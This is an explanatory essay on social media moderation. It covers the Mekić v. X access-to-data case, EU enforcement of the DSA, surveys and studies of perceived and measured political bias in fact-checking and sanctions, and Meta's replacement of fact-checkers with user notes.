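X mainly argued on appeal that people with bad intentions could use the Guano notes to work out how its filters operate. They could compare the recorded actions with the posts that triggered them and infer which words the software looks for. Even if Mekić's notes were harmless, others could demand theirs if he received them.

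Irion and colleagues answer that the notes record the results of moderation but not the logic behind them. Mekić's notes would reveal that X monitors the word "kinderporno", which anyone could have guessed. Later requests would also be less useful to evaders than X feared. A platform may ask for proof of identity when it has reason to doubt who is asking, and people who run abusive accounts tend to avoid giving it. Modern filters often combine several methods and change constantly, so reconstructing one would take large-scale, repeated analysis. Evaders can already learn a good deal by posting something and checking whether it stays visible, as ordinary users do when they suspect a shadow ban.

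They also argue from the GDPR's requirement that companies design their systems to respect people's rights. If revealing a few parameters would break a filter, they say, its owner should have built a better one. Accepting fragility as an excuse would reward companies for building filters that they can't explain without breaking them.

The three academics worked without pay and said they had no stake in the outcome, but they had not seen the uncensored notes and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out every risk. Their reply is strongest for individual cases, because an author needs an explanation of only one decision, and an evader would need many to learn where the boundary lies. But someone who controls thousands of accounts could collect that many. The Court of Appeal's treatment of timestamps is a sensible response because it withheld the detail that would help such a person and left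 Mekić enough to check what had happened.

The evasion argument is also weaker for most misinformation than for child abuse material. An offender who learns which word a filter catches can switch to a code word that other offenders understand. Someone who learns that a post contradicts a council's web page can disguise the wording too, but may also discover that the claim is wrong or show that the web page is wrong.

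### Compliance since the rulings

In 2024, Leerssen wrote that major platforms seriously failed to comply with Article 17. He cited many academic and journalistic accounts of users, including Palestinian activists, who weren't told whether or why platforms had restricted them. These accounts don't measure how often platforms comply, and they leave out users who never notice a restriction.

Private lawsuits can correct only part of this. Leerssen notes that users whose posts are only ranked lower may have no evidence to bring to court. But the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche won €27,279 from Meta over hidden restrictions. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* traces that ruling to the GDPR's rules on disclosing automated decisions.

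Regulators can demand internal records that users never see. By August 2024, the European Commission was investigating whether Facebook and Instagram complied with Article 17, and whether they were open enough about demoting political content. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that the appeal systems on both platforms did not let users explain their side or submit evidence. If that is right, an author who received a good statement of reasons would still have nowhere on the platform to send a correction.

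Mekić asked the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets to act against X, but the regulator declined in March 2025, partly because his civil case was already running. Van Bruggen defended the regulator's freedom to set priorities. She also said that making X obey the appeal ruling was up to the parties, since the government has no role in a civil dispute. Suing may therefore make a regulator less likely to step in, although only the regulator could make X change its practice for everyone.

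By November 2026, courts and EU authorities were putting more pressure on platforms. The Firewall's *Big Tech niet langer immuun*, an overview of how the EU enforces the DSA, describes technology companies as doing everything they can to escape the rules, with support from the American government. But recent rulings signal that the EU is watching compliance closely.

Van Bruggen agreed with the members of parliament that everyone should be able to use the right of access, whatever their legal knowledge or means. Mekić had legal expertise, but he still spent two and a half years getting an appeal court to order X to open his file. Irion and colleagues noted that their opinion on whether Mekić could exercise the right had reached 27 pages, although the GDPR intends the right to be easy to exercise.

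## Suspicion of political bias in fact-checking and removal

For three months, Danny Mekić had reason to suspect that X had punished him for criticising the European Commission. A letter identifying the post that triggered the filter could resolve much of that suspicion, because the suspicion concerned one decision. Other people suspect that a platform or its fact-checkers treat a group such as Republicans or supporters of the Palestinians more harshly than others. That suspicion concerns thousands of decisions, most of them about strangers' posts.

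### Who suspects bias

In early 2019, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked Americans whether fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides or tend to favour one. Answers split almost evenly overall but differed by party, according to Walker and Gottfried's *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor* (2019). The first row below gives the party figures from Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019).

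Pew has since asked about platforms. Earlier results appear in Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) and Pew Research Center (2024). St. Aubin (2026) describes the newest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*. *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026) gives the party split.

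| Share who agreed | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers tend to favour one side | 2019 | 70% | 29% |
| Platforms probably censor political views they object to | 2020 | 90% | 59% |
| Platforms probably censor political views they object to | 2024 | 93% | 74% |
| News organisations have too much political power | 2026 | 69% | 43% |
| Social media companies have too much political power | 2026 | 71% | 69% |

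Democrats have moved towards the Republican view that platforms censor political opinions, though they hold it less firmly. In 2024, 66% of Republicans thought such censorship very likely, compared with 25% of Democrats. Opinions about which side big technology companies favour hardly changed. Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans thought they favoured liberals and 15% thought they favoured conservatives, up from 43% and 11% in 2018.

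The censorship question asks whether platforms "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". Someone who approves of a platform removing lies about an election could answer yes, so the 83% who said yes in 2024 weren't necessarily all complaining. The 2026 question is about power, and a company can have too much power while treating both parties alike. Pew asked about intent again in 2026, and *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (2026) reports that substantial shares of adults think social media companies deliberately keep news from the public.

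Republicans and Democrats also disagree less than they used to about whether online speech should be uncensored. Goldberg (2026), in *Free Speech Online*, compiled surveys showing that the share of Republicans who wanted uncensored speech on the internet fell from 67% to 57% in the three years to 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31% to 41%. By 2025, 60% of Republicans also agreed that free speech doesn't oblige a platform to amplify everyone's views, up from 49%. Many people who suspect bias may therefore accept that platforms will demote some posts but object to how they choose which ones.

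People tend to blame bias when a label looks wrong. For *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood*, Saltz, Barari and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,207 Americans in March 2021. Among strong Republicans, 59% blamed inappropriate labels on biased judgement, as did 43% of strong Democrats. In nearly every group, more people blamed bias than honest mistakes by humans or software.

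The same survey offers a possible reason: four in ten respondents believed that platforms check all or most content for accuracy, and another 17.5% weren't sure. To someone who thinks a platform checks everything, an unlabeled false post from the other side looks deliberately spared, while someone who knows the platform checks only a small fraction is likely to assume it didn't check that post. Elemi's users, who worried that the filter drew only on official sources, had the same trouble interpreting the posts it left alone.

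### Fairness and support

Suspicion of bias matters to a platform partly because people seem to withhold support from measures they consider unfair. In *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) asked 1,010 Americans who use social media at least weekly about ten measures against misinformation. Each person rated eight of them from 1 to 5 for support, fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness. The team told half the participants that platforms would carry out the measures and the other half that the government would.

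For measures carried out by platforms, the fitted relationship was roughly:

support = constant + 0.624 × fairness + 0.302 × effectiveness − 0.065 × intrusiveness

Suppose someone rates a permanent ban 4 for effectiveness and 2 for fairness, rates a label 3 and 4, and finds the two equally intrusive. The model predicts about 0.95 points more support for the label (2 × 0.624 − 0.302). Similarly, many survey participants thought banning repeat offenders would work fairly well, but most did not favour it.

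When the government was in charge, fairness counted for somewhat less (0.544) and effectiveness for more (0.379). Republicans gave fairness slightly more weight than Democrats did. They also rated the measures as less fair, which the team thinks is likely because they believe platforms censor them.

Labels and notices to authors were more popular than removal and demotion. In a later summary, *How Fairness, Effectiveness, & Intrusiveness Shape Public Support*, King (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of participants, including over half of Republicans, supported five of the ten measures. Participants liked notices to authors better, and found them less intrusive, when platforms chose to send them than when the government required it. This preference could matter if American lawmakers copied Article 17, the EU rule that requires such notices.

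The survey can't show that making a measure fairer would win it support. The same people gave both ratings within minutes of each other, and somebody who already likes labels will probably call them fair. Respondents may also have taken "fair" to mean different things, such as equal treatment of the parties, a punishment in proportion to the offence, or a chance to object. King sensibly recommends more transparency and a clear way to appeal, but the survey tested neither. The finding that Reddit users thought removals fairer when moderators explained them is more direct evidence, though those users weren't judging whether a site treated two political camps alike.

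### Who gets sanctioned more

People who suspect unequal treatment are often right that the outcomes are unequal. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Haimson and colleagues, which reported that conservatives, transgender people and Black people had posts and accounts removed more often than other users. A single political slant would not easily explain why both conservatives and transgender people had more removals. The causes may also differ between groups, since one group could break the rules more often while moderators misread another group's posts that break no rules.

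*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines the cause of the gap in sanctions between American conservatives and liberals, using data on 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Trump's supporters as Biden's, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites. Similar patterns appeared in other data from 2016 to 2023, covering 16 countries.

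An article in the magazine Reason takes up the objection that somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation. If left-leaning experts rate the sites, conservatives will seem to share more misinformation whatever they share. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from ordinary people, some on politically balanced panels and others on panels made up only of Republicans. Trump's supporters still shared more links to low-quality sites, which is strong evidence against the charge that liberal raters created the difference.

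A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), instead counted posts that X's Community Notes had marked as misleading, which requires agreement among contributors who usually disagree. Republicans were again flagged more often. But contributors choose which posts to write about, so part of the difference could come from contributors paying closer attention to prominent Republicans.

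MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where some of the research took place, summed up the Twitter study by saying that unequal sanctions are not evidence of biased policies, meaning that a neutral policy could have produced the gap. But a policy slightly harsh on conservatives would have produced a larger gap, and nobody outside Twitter knows how large the gap would have been under a neutral policy. The ratings also applied to websites, while a filter acts on posts, and an unreliable site publishes some accurate stories. Some suspensions were for violations other than misinformation.

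### One filter and two groups

Outsiders usually have only counts to argue from, and a fair filter and a biased one can produce the same counts. In the invented town with the closed bridge, the council's supporters post 10,000 items in one month, and so do its critics. Of the supporters' posts, 2% are false, compared with 6% of the critics' posts. A single filter, which ignores who is posting, catches 80% of false posts and wrongly hides 1% of accurate ones.

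- **Supporters** post 200 false items and 9,800 accurate ones. The filter hides 160 + 98 = 258.
- **Critics** post 600 false items and 9,400 accurate ones. The filter hides 480 + 94 = 574.

Critics have more than twice as many posts hidden, although the filter treats everyone alike. Suppose instead that only 2% of the critics' posts are false, and that the filter is harsher on them, wrongly hiding 414 of their accurate posts. Together with the 160 false posts it hides, the total is again 574.

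| | Supporters | Critics, treated alike | Critics, treated more harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| False posts hidden | 160 | 480 | 160 |
| Accurate posts hidden | 98 | 94 | 414 |
| Total hidden | 258 | 574 | 574 |
| Share of false posts hidden | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accurate posts hidden | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Share of hidden posts that were accurate | 38% | 16% | 72% |

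People can tell a fair filter from a biased one by comparing the share of false posts and the share of accurate posts that it hides from each group. A platform has to publish both shares for each group, because it could hide accurate posts at equal rates and still favour supporters by letting more of their false posts through.

The last row can't show whether the filter is biased. Even when the filter treats everyone alike, 38% of the supporters' hidden posts are accurate, against 16% of the critics', because supporters post fewer falsehoods and so mistakes make up a larger share of their hidden posts. A newspaper that saw only those percentages might report that the filter was biased against supporters. Success rates on appeal have the same defect, since people appeal only against what the platform has hidden.

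To calculate the two useful rates, the platform needs a random sample of all posts, including those it left alone, and reviewers who can't see who wrote a post or what the filter did with it. A thousand accurate posts from each group would be enough to tell the two filters apart. If the filter treated both groups equally, the reviewers would find about 10 wrongly hidden posts in each thousand. If it treated critics more harshly, they would find about 10 among the supporters' posts and 42 among the critics', a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Measuring how many falsehoods the filter catches takes a bigger sample, because only about 20 in every thousand supporters' posts are false. Saltz and colleagues urged platforms to measure and report false positives, and checking for bias would require reporting them by group.

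Giving a reason for every hidden post could not replace these figures. A good notice would show the critic who reported the bridge closure that the filter was wrong about that post, but the critic still couldn't tell whether 93 or 413 other critics had accurate posts hidden that month.

A filter can be biased even when every reason it gives is correct. Suppose it catches 80% of critics' false posts but only 40% of the 200 false posts by supporters. People whose false posts are hidden get accurate notices, but nobody is notified about the 120 false posts by supporters that stayed up.

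A weakness of the error rates is that someone must decide which posts are false. Suppose the reviewers count 600 false posts by critics, and the critics insist that 400 of those are true. By the critics' count, the filter hid 320 of those 400 accurate posts (80%) as well as the 94 that everyone agrees were mistakes, for a total of 414, the figure in the last column. Both columns can describe the same filter making the same decisions, with the two sides disagreeing about those 400 posts. The Republican-only panels in the Twitter study were a useful check because an audit by people whom one side distrusts will not convince that side, even if the arithmetic is correct.

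### Arabic posts on Facebook

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users accused Facebook of suppressing support for the Palestinians. Activists gave the app one-star ratings, and its score in Google's app store fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in less than a month. Some people wrote Arabic without its dots, an old form of the script, so that Facebook's software couldn't read it.

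Magdy and colleagues asked Arab users to send in posts that Facebook had deleted and collected 448 usable ones. Most were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and 41% concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders, including Hamas. Facebook was mostly enforcing rules on hate speech and praise for violent groups, so the results are only weak evidence about misinformation filters. But the participants had a similar suspicion of political bias, and 93% called Facebook "highly biased". Two-thirds of participants had appealed, but only 16 got the restriction lifted, about one in 20 of those who tried.

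The team then hired Arab annotators, ten for each post, to judge the posts against a translation of Facebook's rules. The annotators didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had deleted them. They found no violation in 59.4% of their 4,480 judgements. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators found no violation, and for 33%, at least seven found one.

The annotators readily marked hate speech as a violation, including when it was aimed at Jews, so they weren't simply defending their own side. They disagreed with Facebook mainly over support for Palestinians and for the resistance. One deleted post was a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Facebook's rules forbid praise of people engaged in terrorism, and Facebook presumably considers Yassin one of them. None of the ten annotators personally thought the post should be removed. A notice saying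 "this post praises the founder of Hamas" would be accurate, but the post's author would still think the rule was biased.

These results can't show how often Facebook wrongly deletes Arabic posts. Participants found the form through a researcher's own Facebook account and sent in posts whose deletion they had reason to resent. The team had no sample of posts that Facebook left up and no pro-Israeli posts for comparison, so its figures resemble the last row of the invented example, the one that misleads. (The researchers say openly that two of the three sympathise with the Palestinians.)

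The company itself provided better evidence of unequal treatment in July 2024, when it acknowledged that it had been banning posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr". It said it would now allow them unless they broke another rule. A ban on an Arabic word falls almost entirely on people who write in Arabic. A system-level explanation would have shown users this unequal treatment, which neither a count of deletions nor a notice on one post could.

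### Meta drops its American fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers with notes written by users, starting in the United States. Until then, fact-checking organisations had rated posts, and Meta had labeled and demoted those they rated false.

Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, gave its reasons in *More speech and fewer mistakes*. He argued that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these had affected what the fact-checkers chose to check and how. As a result, he wrote, the programme had penalised posts that many people would regard as legitimate political debate. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, went further and said the fact-checkers had destroyed more trust than they had created.

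Kaplan also estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, a serious error rate for a company removing millions of items a day. But the estimate covers removals of every kind, while fact-checkers' ratings led to labels and demotion. His announcement made a claim about political bias but gave no error rates by group, so the estimate can't show whether more of the mistakes affected conservatives.

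Angie Drobnic Holan, who directed the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had never removed anyone's posts and had only added information to them. Meta decided how a rating affected a post's reach. Critics also pointed to the timing, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Holan was right about removals, but her reply did not address Kaplan's complaint about the choice of claims. If fact-checkers check one party's claims twice as often, that party will get more labels even when every rating is correct. Neither side published the figures that would show whether this had happened.

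Fact-checkers' labels can reduce the sharing of false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Glauser describes a 2023 experiment with more than 14,000 Americans, led by the marketing researcher Cameron Martel. The labels cut sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. In a later study, Martel and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people as judges. A lay jury could match or beat the experts if it was large, had equal numbers from each party and discussed the question. Raters on Community Notes mostly vote without discussion.

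Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025 and began showing notes instead. It then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It had also narrowed what its software looked for, and a filter that acts less often makes fewer mistakes. If the filter in the invented town hid half as many posts of each kind, its mistakes would fall from 192 to 96, but the number of false posts it missed would rise from 160 to 480. Critics would still lose more than twice as many posts as supporters.

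Notes are unlikely to make the outcomes equal either, since Republicans got more of them on X. Republicans may accept notes more easily, because Trump supporters trusted them a little more than flags from experts, though less than Biden supporters did. In April 2026, Martel told Glauser that notes, software and professional fact-checkers would work best together, with regular outside checks on their accuracy, but he saw no willingness among companies to pay for this.
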